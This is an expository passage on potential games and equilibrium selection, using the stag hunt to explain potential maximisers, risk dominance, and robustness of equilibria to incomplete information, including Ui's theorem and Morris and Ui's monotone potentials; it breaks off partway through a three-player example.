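# Potential maximisers as a way of choosing among equilibria

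## Potential functions and the equilibria that maximise them

In game theory, a potential game is a game in which a single function, the potential, describes every player's incentive to change action. Many such games have several equilibria, and a common prediction is that people will play the one with the highest potential, called the potential maximiser. Economists have used potential games to study price discrimination by oligopolists, technology adoption under uncertainty and collective action. Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023), in *Some coordination problems are harder than others*, list these applications and add that the maximiser often serves as an "ad hoc equilibrium selection device". They also cite theorems that would justify choosing it in some games.

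### Games with several equilibria

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every action profile, which is a combination of one action per player. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player could gain by changing only their own action. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. An equilibrium in which no player randomises is called pure. The definition does not rank equilibria, so when a game has two or more, it rules out some behaviour but does not predict which equilibrium will be played.

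The stag hunt is the usual illustration. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) takes the story from Rousseau, who imagined a party of deer hunters in which each man must stay at his post, but any of them will run off after a passing hare. In the two-player version, each hunter chooses Stag or Hare. A hunter who chooses Hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If both choose Stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who chooses Stag alone gets nothing. The last column gives a potential for the game.

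| Player 1, player 2 | Payoffs | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | 4, 4 | 1 |
| Stag, Hare | 0, 3 | 0 |
| Hare, Stag | 3, 0 | 0 |
| Hare, Hare | 3, 3 | 3 |

A hunter who abandons Stag-Stag alone loses 1, and a hunter who abandons Hare-Hare alone loses 3. Both profiles are therefore equilibria.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of equilibrium selection used two criteria that select different equilibria here. A payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player more than any other equilibrium does, so Stag-Stag is payoff-dominant. In a coordination game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. That product is 1 × 1 = 1 at Stag-Stag and 3 × 3 = 9 at Hare-Hare, so Hare-Hare is risk-dominant.

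The reasoning behind risk dominance starts from what each player believes the other will do. A hunter who thinks the other will choose Stag with probability p expects 4p from Stag and 3 from Hare, so Stag is better only if p is above 3/4. As Skyrms points out, a cautious hunter who thinks the other equally likely to do either will go for the hare. Skyrms concludes that rational hunters need "a measure of trust" to get the stag, not that they must miss it. Harsanyi and Selten at first put payoff dominance ahead of risk dominance; Harsanyi reversed the order in 1995.

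### Exact, weighted and ordinal potentials

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave potential games their general definition in 1996, in a paper called *Potential Games*. Write uᵢ for player i's payoff, aᵢ and aᵢ′ for two of that player's actions, and a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone else. A function P of the action profile is an exact potential if, for every player and every such switch,

uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = P(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

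A weighted potential satisfies the same equation with the right-hand side multiplied by a positive number wᵢ, fixed for each player. For an ordinal potential, the two sides only need to have the same sign, so P rises when the deviator gains, falls when the deviator loses, and stays the same otherwise. "Potential" without an adjective means an exact potential.

The numbers in the table pass the test. A hunter who leaves Stag-Stag loses 1, and the potential falls from 1 to 0. A hunter who leaves Hare-Hare loses 3, and the potential falls from 3 to 0. Since the game is symmetric, these two checks cover every possible switch.

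Two potentials for the same game can differ only by a constant, so they have the same maximisers. The players can get from any profile to any other by changing their actions one at a time. At each step the potential must change by the mover's gain, so the payoffs alone fix the total difference in potential between the two profiles. From Stag-Stag to Hare-Hare, for example, the first hunter to switch loses 1 and the second gains 3, so the potential must rise by 3 − 1 = 2. Milchtaich (2023), in *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games*, compares this total change in potential to work in physics, with incentives as the forces, and reads it as the players' overall incentive to move from one profile to the other.

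The same argument explains why most games have no potential, since a potential requires the gains along every closed loop of switches to add up to zero. Morris and Ui (2002), in *Generalized Potentials and Robust Sets of Equilibria*, give a three-action game with a loop of four switches in which every mover gains 1. No function can rise four times in a row and end where it began, so this game lacks even an ordinal potential.

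If a game has a potential, a profile is a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when no single player's switch would raise the potential. No switch can raise it at a global maximum, so a potential maximiser is always an equilibrium. Every finite potential game therefore has a pure equilibrium, because at least one of its finitely many profiles must have the highest potential. Players can also reach an equilibrium if they take turns switching to strategies that benefit them, since each switch raises the potential and the process has to stop.

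Players who improve their payoffs one at a time need not reach the potential maximiser. Two hunters who start at Stag-Stag stay there because the potential is lower at both neighbouring profiles, even though it is higher at Hare-Hare. Morris and Ui therefore separate two uses of potentials. Robert Rosenthal used one in 1973 to find pure equilibria, and later writers used them to choose among equilibria. An ordinal potential is enough to find equilibria but not to choose among them, because it only has to match the signs of the players' payoff changes. In the stag hunt, a function worth 5 at Stag-Stag, 3 at Hare-Hare and 0 elsewhere meets this condition, yet it is highest at Stag-Stag instead of Hare-Hare.

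Finding the potential's global maximum can also be much harder than finding an equilibrium. Deligkas and colleagues studied networks in which each player picks one of two actions and uses it with every neighbour. When players want to match their neighbours, an efficient algorithm finds the maximiser by solving a minimum-cut problem, which means splitting a graph in two by removing edges with the smallest total weight. The problem is NP-hard when players want to differ from their neighbours, so computer scientists believe no efficient general method exists for that case.

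### What the potential leaves out

In any potential game, a player's payoff is the potential plus a term that depends only on what the others do. In the stag hunt, this term is 3 if the other hunter chooses Stag and 0 if the other chooses Hare. At Stag-Stag, a hunter's payoff of 4 is therefore a potential of 1 plus 3. A hunter's own action cannot change this term, so it does not affect best responses and is not part of the potential, but it is the only reason both hunters prefer Stag-Stag.

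Milchtaich gives two stag hunts with the same potential, which is 3 at one equilibrium, 1 at the other and 0 everywhere else. The equilibrium with potential 3 is better for both players in one game and worse for both in the other. Adding 3 to every payoff in the game where it is worse gives the stag hunt in the table. Maximising the potential selects this equilibrium in both games, so it cannot be a rule for finding what is good for the players.

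The potential maximiser is the best outcome of a substitute game in which every player receives the potential as a payoff. Each player's best responses are the same as in the original game, whatever the player believes about the others, and Morris and Ui show that this holds for weighted potentials too. In the substitute stag hunt, both hunters get 3 at Hare-Hare and 1 at Stag-Stag, and their interests coincide completely. The real hunters have the same incentives but different interests, since both prefer Stag-Stag to Hare-Hare.

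### Two players and two actions

In the stag hunt, the potential maximiser is the risk-dominant equilibrium. The same is true of every two-player, two-action coordination game if weighted potentials are allowed.

Call the actions A and B, and suppose that (A,A) and (B,B) are both equilibria that a player strictly loses by leaving. Let αᵢ be player i's loss from leaving (A,A) alone and βᵢ the loss from leaving (B,B) alone. A weighted potential has to satisfy

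P(A,A) − P(B,A) = α₁/w₁

P(B,B) − P(A,B) = β₁/w₁

P(A,A) − P(A,B) = α₂/w₂

P(B,B) − P(B,A) = β₂/w₂

Two routes lead from (B,B) to (A,A). If player 2 switches first, the potential changes by α₁/w₁ − β₂/w₂ in all. If player 1 switches first, it changes by α₂/w₂ − β₁/w₁. The two totals agree when (α₁ + β₁)/w₁ equals (α₂ + β₂)/w₂, and the choice wᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢ achieves that. So a weighted potential always exists, and

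P(A,A) − P(B,B) = (α₁α₂ − β₁β₂) / ((α₁ + β₁)(α₂ + β₂)).

Because the denominator is positive, the potential is higher at (A,A) than at (B,B) exactly when α₁α₂ exceeds β₁β₂, which is the condition for (A,A) to be risk-dominant. The profiles (A,B) and (B,A) cannot be maximisers, since a single switch from either one raises P.

In symmetric games the weights are equal, so an exact potential is enough. Miękisz (2019), in *Long-run behavior of games with many players*, sets the potential equal to the deviation loss at each equilibrium and to zero elsewhere. In the stag hunt, this gives the values 1 and 3.

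Weights matter when the players' losses differ. Suppose player 1 loses 4 by leaving (A,A) and 1 by leaving (B,B), while player 2 loses 2 and 6 respectively. The products of the losses are 8 and 6, so (A,A) maximises the weighted potential. The sums are 6 and 7, which would favour (B,B), but rescaling one player's payoffs can reverse that ranking without changing the ranking by products.

The difference in potential can also be expressed in terms of beliefs. Let pᵢ be the lowest probability that player i must give to the other player choosing A for A to be a best response. Then pᵢ = βᵢ/(αᵢ + βᵢ), and the difference in potential above simplifies to 1 − p₁ − p₂. The equilibrium in which both players choose A therefore maximises the potential if the two thresholds add up to less than 1. Both thresholds are 3/4 for Stag and 1/4 for Hare, so Hare maximises the potential.

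This agreement depends on the game being small. A two-by-two game has one independent loop of switches, and adjusting the ratio of the two weights is enough to make the weighted payoff changes around it sum to zero. A three-by-three game has four independent loops but only one ratio to adjust. The payoffs must therefore satisfy three further equations, which almost any small change in the payoffs would violate. For this reason, *Monotone and local potential maximizers in symmetric 3x3 supermodular games* (Oyama and Takahashi, 2009) describes potential games beyond the two-by-two case as nongeneric.

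### A refinement in search of a reason

Monderer and Shapley observed that the potential's maximisers form a subset of the Nash equilibria, and wrote that "at least technically, the potential defines a refinement concept". A refinement is any rule that discards some of the equilibria, and they gave no reason why players should follow this one. They had no economic interpretation of the potential, though they noted that its maximisers matched some laboratory results.

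Even the substitute game, in which everyone's payoff is the potential, does not settle which equilibrium to choose. One of its two equilibria gives each player 3 and the other gives each player 1. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, whose notion of strategic stability is one of the strictest refinements, held that they had nothing to say about choosing between such equilibria, even though one is better for both players. In their view, as Milchtaich reports, the choice is part of the bargaining before play, not part of the game.

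Ui (1998), in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games*, quoted the remark about refinement and asked what could justify it. Ui answered that the maximiser survives small perturbations of the players' information. An elaboration of a game is a game of incomplete information in which, with high probability, all players know that their payoffs are those of the original. An equilibrium is robust if every elaboration close enough to the original has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. Ui proved that a unique potential maximiser is robust, at least when any player whose payoffs differ from the original has a single action that is best whatever the others do. Robustness doesn't rule out other equilibria in the elaboration, and Ui left open whether another equilibrium of the original game might also be robust.

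Work on global games uses "selected" in a more demanding sense: the selected equilibrium is the only one that remains when each player sees the payoffs through a slightly noisy private signal. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that in two-by-two games, as the noise vanishes, repeated deletion of dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium, which rules out Stag-Stag. This result assumes a particular source of uncertainty, whereas robustness has to hold for every nearby elaboration. The theorem also takes the players' attitudes to risk as given. *Playing it Safe* (2023) supplies a condition on payoffs under which a risk-dominant equilibrium stays risk-dominant as players become more averse to risk. Hare-Hare stays risk-dominant because Hare yields 3 whatever the other player does.

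In models of learning, players revise their actions repeatedly, usually for the better but with occasional mistakes, and the selected state is the one they occupy most often in the long run. Miękisz uses the standard definition, under which a state is stochastically stable if its long-run probability stays above zero as the probability of mistakes goes to zero.

In the model of *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation* (2025), where agents form and drop links, a process without shocks settles in some Nash equilibrium and stays there. If there are shocks and they shrink towards zero, the long-run probability in a potential game spreads evenly over the potential-maximising equilibria, and the probability of the other equilibria goes to zero. Skyrms describes the same effect for a large population playing the stag hunt in randomly matched pairs. Chance occasionally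 knocks the population out of either convention, but if the chance element is small, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. This describes frequencies over a very long run, so two hunters who meet once cannot infer from it what to expect of each other.

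## Why a unique maximiser survives small doubts about payoffs

Anyone who predicts play from the stag hunt's payoff table assumes that both hunters know the payoffs, that each knows the other knows them, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge. In *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (1995, published in *Econometrica* in 1997), Kajii and Morris asked which equilibria remain possible when this assumption is slightly wrong. Ui's theorem gives the answer for potential games with a unique potential maximiser.

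### Games with uncertain payoffs

A player's type is everything they privately know, including their own payoffs and their beliefs about the other players. A common prior is a single probability distribution over combinations of types. Each player learns their own type and uses the common prior to work out how likely the others' types are. A strategy gives an action, possibly a random one, for each of the player's possible types. In a Bayes Nash equilibrium, every type's action maximises that player's expected payoff, given the others' strategies.

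An ε-elaboration has the same players and actions as the original game, and with probability 1 − ε every player knows that their own payoffs are the original ones. A normal type is one that knows this about its own payoffs. Other types are rare, but their payoffs can differ from the original ones by any amount. In a canonical elaboration, every type that isn't normal is committed, meaning that it has one action that is strictly best whatever the other players do.

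An action profile a* is robust if, for every δ > 0, there is some ε̄ > 0 such that every ε-elaboration with ε ≤ ε̄ has a Bayes Nash equilibrium in which the players choose a* with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition limits how likely unusual payoffs are but does not directly limit what players believe about one another's beliefs, so a tiny ε can have large effects.

### How a rare type can overturn an equilibrium

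Suppose that chance picks a whole number n, starting from 0, with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ. Each hunter gets only partial information about n. The first few cases are:

| n | Probability | Hunter 1 learns that n is | Hunter 2 learns that n is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ε | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | ε(1 − ε) | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | ε(1 − ε)² | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | ε(1 − ε)³ | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |

If n is 0, hunter 2 is committed to Hare. Otherwise, both hunters have the usual stag hunt payoffs, and each knows their own.

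When hunter 1 learns that n is 0 or 1, the probability of 0 is 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than half. The chance that hunter 2 chooses Stag is therefore below the threshold of 3/4, so hunter 1 takes the hare. When hunter 2 learns that n is 1 or 2, the probability of 1 is again slightly more than half. Hunter 1 takes the hare when n is 1, so hunter 2 does too. The same reasoning applies to every later type. If ε is 0.01, the probability is 0.99 that both hunters know their payoffs are those of the stag hunt, yet in the only equilibrium neither of them ever hunts stag.

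Kajii and Morris used this chain for a simpler coordination game, following Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 argument. When n is 50, hunter 1 knows that hunter 2 has ordinary payoffs, hunter 2 knows that hunter 1 knows it, and so on for dozens of levels, but not forever. The first level where this fails is enough to start the reasoning that leads to Hare.

Hare-Hare is much harder to overturn. If hunter 2 is instead committed to Stag when n is 0, hunter 1 still assigns this case a probability only slightly above half, which is too low to make Stag worthwhile. For Stag to spread, each value of n must be at most a third as likely as the one before, so that each hunter in turn is at least 3/4 sure that the other will play Stag. Together, these values of n have probability at most ε(1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …) = 1.5ε. With ε = 0.02, the hunters' behaviour changes at most 3 per cent of the time.

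### Conditions on beliefs

An equilibrium is p-dominant, for a list of probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, if each player i does best to play their part whenever they think the probability that all the others will play theirs is at least pᵢ. Stag-Stag is p-dominant with both probabilities equal to 3/4, and Hare-Hare with both equal to 1/4. Kajii and Morris proved that a p-dominant equilibrium is robust if the probabilities add up to less than 1.

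With two players, the reason is visible in the chains. A player abandons the equilibrium only after giving probability of at least 1 − pᵢ to the other having done so. A link that turns player i can therefore be at most pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) times as likely as the link before it. Over two links the probability shrinks by a factor of at least

p₁p₂ / ((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)),

which is below 1 exactly when p₁ + p₂ is below 1. The chain's total probability then cannot exceed a fixed multiple of ε. If the sum is 1 or more, the links can shrink so slowly that the chain covers every type, as it did with Stag-Stag.

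For any number of players, the theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which they play the p-dominant profile with probability at least

1 − ε(1 − min pᵢ)/(1 − Σpᵢ).

For Hare-Hare the bound is 1 − 1.5ε, so no arrangement of types can disrupt it more than the chain that spreads Stag. The bound requires a common prior. If players start from different priors, each can be almost certain that payoffs are normal without the necessary beliefs about each other's beliefs.

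A second sufficient condition for robustness is that the game has only one correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws an action profile from a known distribution and privately tells each player their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody can gain by disobeying. Types in an elaboration can serve the same purpose as the mediator's messages, because they are private and may be correlated. Kajii and Morris showed that any equilibrium of an ε-elaboration produces behaviour that is nearly a correlated equilibrium of the original game, in that a player could gain at most ε times the range of payoffs by disobeying. As ε shrinks, behaviour must approach the set of correlated equilibria, so if the game has only one, that one is robust.

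Matching pennies, in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, has a unique correlated equilibrium, in which each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4. In one elaboration every type chooses heads or tails with certainty, but the average over types, which is what robustness concerns, still approaches 1/4 for each outcome. The uniqueness condition doesn't apply to the stag hunt, because the stag hunt has more than one Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium.

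Some games have no robust equilibrium at all. In an example from Kajii and Morris, three players choose Heads, Tails or Safe. Safe always pays 1/4. A player who chooses Heads or Tails gets 1 if one particular opponent chooses the opposite side, loses 1 if that opponent chooses the same side, and gets 0 if that opponent chooses Safe. Player 1's opponent is player 3, player 3's is player 2, and player 2's is player 1. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose Safe, and a player who deviated alone would get 0 instead of 1/4.

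A player who is more than 5/8 sure which side of the coin the opponent will choose does better to choose the other side. The example starts with rare types committed to Heads or Tails and builds a chain in which each later type is at least 2/3 sure of the opponent's side, so nobody chooses Safe, however small ε is. The same failure occurs with slightly different payoffs. The game also has no potential, because the players can make six switches in a row among the profiles of Heads and Tails, each of which gains the mover 2, and end where they began.

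These failures require long chains of correlated types. If the number of possible states has a fixed limit, or if players' types are independent, every strict equilibrium is robust. An equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates alone does worse. Suppose hunter 2 is committed to Hare with probability 0.01 and hunter 1's type carries no information about this. Hunter 1 can then remain 99 per cent sure that hunter 2 will play Stag, far above the 75 per cent needed to make Stag worthwhile. In a finite version of the three-player example, the chain has more than 2/ε equally likely states, or over 200 when ε is 0.01.

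### A proof from the expected potential

Ui's proof does not need to follow beliefs about beliefs. It starts by averaging the original game's potential over all the types in a canonical elaboration. Write P(t) for the prior probability of a combination of types t, σ(a|t) for the probability that strategies σ lead to action profile a when the types are t, and G for the potential. The expected potential is

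V(σ) = Σₜ P(t) Σₐ σ(a|t)G(a).

This formula uses G even where a committed type has completely different payoffs, so V does not describe the incentives of committed types. But it exactly describes those of normal types, because a normal type's payoff is G plus a term that its own action cannot change, even when some other players are committed. If a player changes action only at normal types, that player's expected payoff therefore changes by the same amount as V.

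Let every committed type play its dominant action, and let the actions of the normal types be chosen to maximise V. Ui proves separately that a maximum exists even if there are infinitely many types. The strategies that achieve it form a Bayes Nash equilibrium, because a profitable change at normal types would raise V above its maximum, and committed types cannot improve on their dominant actions.

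The last step shows that this equilibrium almost always produces the potential maximiser. Let G* be the highest value of the potential, reached only at a*, and let G′ and G″ be its second-highest and lowest values. If every normal type played its part in a*, the potential would be G* with probability 1 − ε and at least G″ otherwise. The expected potential would then be at least (1 − ε)G* + εG″, and the strategies that maximise V must do at least as well.

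Let q be the probability that those maximising strategies produce a*. Any other profile has a potential of at most G′, so their expected potential is at most qG* + (1 − q)G′. Combining the two bounds gives

(1 − ε)G* + εG″ ≤ qG* + (1 − q)G′,

and solving for q gives

q ≥ 1 − ε(G* − G″)/(G* − G′).

As ε goes to zero, q goes to 1, which is what robustness to canonical elaborations requires.

In the stag hunt, G* is 3 at Hare-Hare, G′ is 1 at Stag-Stag and G″ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1.5ε, the same as from p-dominance. If ε is 0.02, the hunters play Hare-Hare with probability at least 0.97 in some equilibrium of the elaboration. The chain that spreads Stag can bring this probability arbitrarily close to 0.97, so no better guarantee is possible.

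The size of the guarantee depends on the gap between the two highest potentials. If the second-highest potential were 2.9 instead of 1, the same ε would guarantee a probability of only 0.4. If two profiles tie for the highest potential, the argument fails because the gap, G* − G′, is zero. In an example from Kajii and Morris, two players each get 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. A chain of types can start from either action and spread through the whole game, so neither equilibrium is robust.

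The expected potential, V, also explains how the first chain overturned Stag-Stag. In the original game, the potential must fall from 1 to 0 before it rises to 3 at Hare-Hare. Suppose all normal hunters in the chain begin with Stag, and hunter 1 then switches to Hare on learning that n is 0 or 1. If n is 0, the potential rises from 0 to 3; if n is 1, it falls from 1 to 0. Since the two cases are almost equally likely, V rises by about 2ε. Each later switch along the chain also raises V, so it reaches 3 without ever falling.

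### Games beyond the reach of p-dominance

p-dominance was already enough to show which equilibrium of the stag hunt survives small doubts about payoffs, but Ui gives a game where it is not enough. In this game, both players receive the number in the chosen cell, so the payoffs form a potential.

| | a₂ | b₂ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| b₁ | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| c₁ | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The profiles (a₁, a₂), (b₁, b₂) and (c₁, c₂) are all strict equilibria, so the game has more than one correlated equilibrium. To test (a₁, a₂) for p-dominance, suppose player 1 expects a₂ with probability λ and c₂ otherwise. Action a₁ then yields 4λ and c₁ yields 2λ + 3(1 − λ), so a₁ is best only if λ is at least 3/5. Player 2 faces the same threshold when choosing between a₂ and b₂ against a mixture of a₁ and b₁, so the two probabilities add up to at least 6/5. For each of the other two equilibria the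 sum is at least 1.3, so none of the three passes the test.

The potential reaches its maximum of 4 only at (a₁, a₂). Its next highest value is 3, at the other two equilibria, and its lowest is 0. The theorem therefore guarantees (a₁, a₂) a probability of at least 1 − 4ε, which is 0.92 when ε is 0.02.

The difference between the two tests grows with the number of players. Suppose ten people choose between two actions. Everyone gets x if all choose the first, 1 if all choose the second, and 0 otherwise. Each player's threshold for the first equilibrium is 1/(1 + x), so the ten thresholds add up to less than 1 only if x is above 9. The potential is the common payoff, so the first equilibrium is its unique maximiser whenever x is above 1. A small advantage for everyone is therefore enough for robustness to canonical elaborations, but when x is close to 1, the guarantee is useful only if the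 unusual types are very rare.

### Other equilibria and other elaborations

The theorem guarantees only that an equilibrium close to the maximiser exists, and the players may not choose it. In the elaboration with independent types, Stag-Stag and Hare-Hare both remain equilibria among the normal hunters, and robustness gives neither hunter a reason to expect one over the other. Kajii and Morris saw robustness as a reason for an analyst to be fairly confident in a prediction when the exact information structure is unknown, and did not want readers to treat it as a new refinement.

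Rubinstein and others had argued that people with limited reasoning ability may ignore the higher levels of belief and act as if payoffs were common knowledge. Kajii and Morris objected to treating this as the general rule. They suggested that such people might play an efficient or otherwise prominent equilibrium when someone has publicly announced the payoffs, but that when payoffs are not common knowledge, they might choose an action that belongs to an equilibrium whatever the details of the situation. Hunters who heard a public announcement would then go for the stag, and other hunters would take the hare. The case for Hare-Hare therefore depends on how much the players doubt the payoffs.

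The stag hunt has only one robust equilibrium, because the first chain eliminates Stag-Stag. Kajii and Morris proved that almost every two-player, two-action game has exactly one robust equilibrium, and that it is the risk-dominant one when there are two pure equilibria. In larger potential games, showing that no other equilibrium is robust requires conditions that every robust equilibrium must meet, and Ui's theorem does not provide them.

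The definition of an elaboration also requires normal types to know that their payoffs are exactly the original ones. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2025), in *Strict Robustness to Incomplete Information*, compare this with versions in which the payoffs only have to be close. A unique correlated equilibrium still survives, and so does an equilibrium in which each player's action is the only best response whenever that player assigns probability above a threshold pᵢ to the others playing the equilibrium, if the thresholds add up to less than 1, as they do for Hare-Hare.

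Committed types are a more serious restriction. The survey *Refinements and higher-order beliefs* (Kajii and Morris 2020, first circulated in 1997) uses them for simplicity and does not claim that they are the right types to study. The proof from the expected potential depends on them, because it fixes their actions before maximising V. A type with unusual payoffs but no dominant action would respond to the other players. V does not describe that type's incentives, so it could want to switch away from the strategies that maximise V.

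The distinction between canonical and general elaborations makes no difference for the stag hunt, since the p-dominance theorem covers all elaborations. For other potential games, whether a unique maximiser is robust to all elaborations depends partly on which equilibria the nearby game allows. Pram (2019), in *On the equivalence of robustness to canonical and general elaborations*, showed that robustness to canonical elaborations implies robustness to all elaborations if players in the nearby game may use correlated recommendations. A unique potential maximiser is then robust to all elaborations. The solution concept, agent normal form correlated equilibrium, treats each type of each player as a separate agent with a private recommendation that the agent has no reason to disobey. This robustness requirement is weaker than the original one, because a correlated equilibrium close to the maximiser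 satisfies it even if no Bayes Nash equilibrium is close.

Without such recommendations, the two kinds of robustness can differ. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026), which extends the theory to games that begin with private information, credits Satoru Takahashi with showing this in 2020. In Takahashi's example, three players each choose 0 or 1. They all get 0 if all three choices are the same and 1 otherwise, so six of the eight profiles maximise the potential. Every canonical elaboration with a small enough ε has an equilibrium that puts almost all the probability on those six.

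Takahashi then added rare types who randomise in response to the normal types and whose behaviour affects what the normal types want to do. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. All three players therefore make the same choice a quarter of the time, however rare the added types are.

The six-way tie matters because a small change in the payoffs could leave a single maximiser that is also a strict equilibrium. Each player in Takahashi's elaboration has only one normal type, and a strict equilibrium survives such an elaboration if the unusual types are rare enough. A counterexample with a unique maximiser would need elaborations with more and more normal types as ε shrinks. Takahashi could neither construct such a counterexample nor prove that none exists.

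## Monotone potentials and when survival requires one

Ui's theorem covers only games that have a potential, and few games larger than two-by-two have one. But the proof requires only that normal types have no reason to depart from the strategies that maximise the expected potential, so a function that roughly captures best responses can sometimes replace the potential. Morris and Ui weakened the potential in two ways. A generalised potential ranks sets of actions instead of single profiles, and a monotone potential bounds players' incentives in one direction instead of matching them. Ui's theorem and the p-dominance theorem, which had separate proofs, both follow from their results.

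### Potentials on sets of actions

In one of Morris and Ui's examples, two players each choose 0, 1 or 2.

| Actions chosen | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose 0, or both choose 1 | 3 | 2 |
| One chooses 0 and the other 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Both choose 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only one of them chooses 2 | 0 | 0 |

When both players choose between actions 0 and 1, player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ, as in matching pennies, so the game has no potential. The only pure equilibrium is (2, 2). It fails the p-dominance test because action 2 is guaranteed to be best only for a player who believes the other will choose it with probability at least 3/4.

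Now treat actions 0 and 1 as a block. Either action yields at least 2 when the opponent also plays in the block. A player who believes the opponent will do so with probability at least 1/3 therefore expects at least 2/3 from either action in the block, and at most 2/3 from action 2. Suppose each player chooses between the block {0, 1} and the full set {0, 1, 2}, and let a function F equal 2 if both choose the block, 1 if both choose the full set, and 0 otherwise. The block then has the higher expected F exactly when the opponent chooses it with probability above 1/3, and in that case it also contains a best response in the original game.

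A function F is a generalised potential if, for any belief a player holds about which sets the others will choose, and however the others then pick actions within those sets, the set with the highest expected F contains one of the player's best responses. If several sets tie, the condition applies to the largest. Morris and Ui proved that when a single combination of sets maximises F, the correlated equilibria inside it form a robust set, meaning that every close enough elaboration has an equilibrium with behaviour near one of those correlated equilibria. Inside the block, the example has only one correlated equilibrium, in which each player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that equilibrium is robust.

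The example includes the full set of actions to cover types that have unusual payoffs but no dominant action, which Ui's proof could not handle. Morris and Ui assign such a type the full set, which always contains its best response. If every player has the full set available, the result holds for all elaborations, not only canonical ones.

A set of equilibria can also be robust when no single equilibrium is. Morris and Ui give a version of the three-player game of Heads, Tails and Safe in which everyone gets 1 if all choose Safe. If nobody chooses Safe, each player gets 3 for differing from a particular opponent and 2 for matching that opponent. In all other cases everyone gets 0. No single correlated equilibrium of this game is robust, but the set of correlated equilibria in which nobody chooses Safe is robust.

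Larger sets give weaker predictions. Every game has a trivial generalised potential, defined on one set that contains all the actions, and its maximiser rules out no more than correlated equilibrium does. Morris and Ui left open how to tell whether a robust set is as small as possible.

### Bounding incentives instead of matching them

A monotone potential requires each player's actions to have an order, such as low to high effort. It is a function defined for a particular action profile a\*, which must be its only maximiser. When a player is restricted to actions at or above their action in a\*, then for every belief about the others, some best response under the potential must be at least as high as some best response under the real payoffs. When the player is restricted to actions at or below it, some best response under the potential must be at least as low. The potential may therefore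 exaggerate a player's incentive to move away from a\*, but it may not understate it.

The next example, also from Morris and Ui, is a symmetric two-player game. The table gives a player's payoff and the value of a function v for each action the opponent might choose.

| Own action | Payoff against 0 | Payoff against 1 | Payoff against 2 | v against 0 | v against 1 | v against 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
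| 0 | 5 | 3 | −4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

A player who moves from 0 to 1 gains −2, 4 or 8, depending on the opponent's action, and each gain is twice the change in v. A player who moves from 1 to 2 gains −3, −1 or 2, which equals the change in v. A weighted potential would have to use the same factor for both steps, and this game has no weighted potential. None of its three pure equilibria passes the p-dominance test either.

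Morris and Ui call v a local potential, because it describes only steps between neighbouring actions. Here v is also a monotone potential, because the second step up is always worth less than the first. Its maximum is at (2, 2), which is therefore robust, although each player gets 6 there and would get 7 at (1, 1).

Morris and Ui use supermodularity to go from the function to an equilibrium of the elaboration. They restrict the normal types to a\* and higher actions, assign the unusual types their highest action, and find the strategies that maximise the expected monotone potential. The same arithmetic as in Ui's proof shows that these strategies produce a\* with probability close to 1. Doing the same with a\* and lower actions gives a second set of strategies, which also almost always produce a\*. The two sets are the upper and lower bounds of a range of strategies.

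Suppose everyone else stays inside the corridor. In a supermodular game, a player most wants a high action when the others are at the upper edge. Even then, the player's best action under the real payoffs is no higher than under the monotone potential, so the player has no reason to go above the corridor. By the same argument, the player has no reason to go below it. For types with unusual payoffs, the corridor spans every action, so they cannot leave it. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees an equilibrium inside the corridor, and that equilibrium almost always produces a\* because both edges do.

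If high actions by some players made others prefer low ones, a player might leave the corridor even when the others stayed well inside it. Morris and Ui therefore require either the game or the monotone potential to be supermodular. A weighted potential with a unique maximiser is a monotone potential for that maximiser. In supermodular games, the maximiser is therefore robust to all elaborations, and Takahashi's example raises no doubt about types without a dominant action.

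### An exact test for two actions

All these conditions are sufficient for robustness, but a profile might be robust without meeting any of them. In *Generalized Belief Operator and Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, Oyama and Takahashi (2020) show that in a generic supermodular game with two actions per player, a profile is robust if and only if it maximises a monotone potential. "Generic" here means that the payoffs do not satisfy certain exact equalities.

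Consider the profile in which everyone chooses 0, or "all 0" for short. Write fᵢ(S) for player i's gain from choosing 1 instead of 0 when the players in the group S choose 1. A monotone potential for all 0 gives each group S a value v(S), with the empty group's value the highest, and each player a positive weight λᵢ, such that

λᵢfᵢ(S) ≤ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

For a weighted potential, this would have to be an equality.

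To illustrate the test, suppose that three identical players all start at 0 and switch to 1 in turn. The table shows each player's gain on switching in two games that differ only in the third player's gain.

| Player switching | Gain in game A | Running total | Gain in game B | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Second | −1 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Third | 2 | −1 | 4 | 1 |

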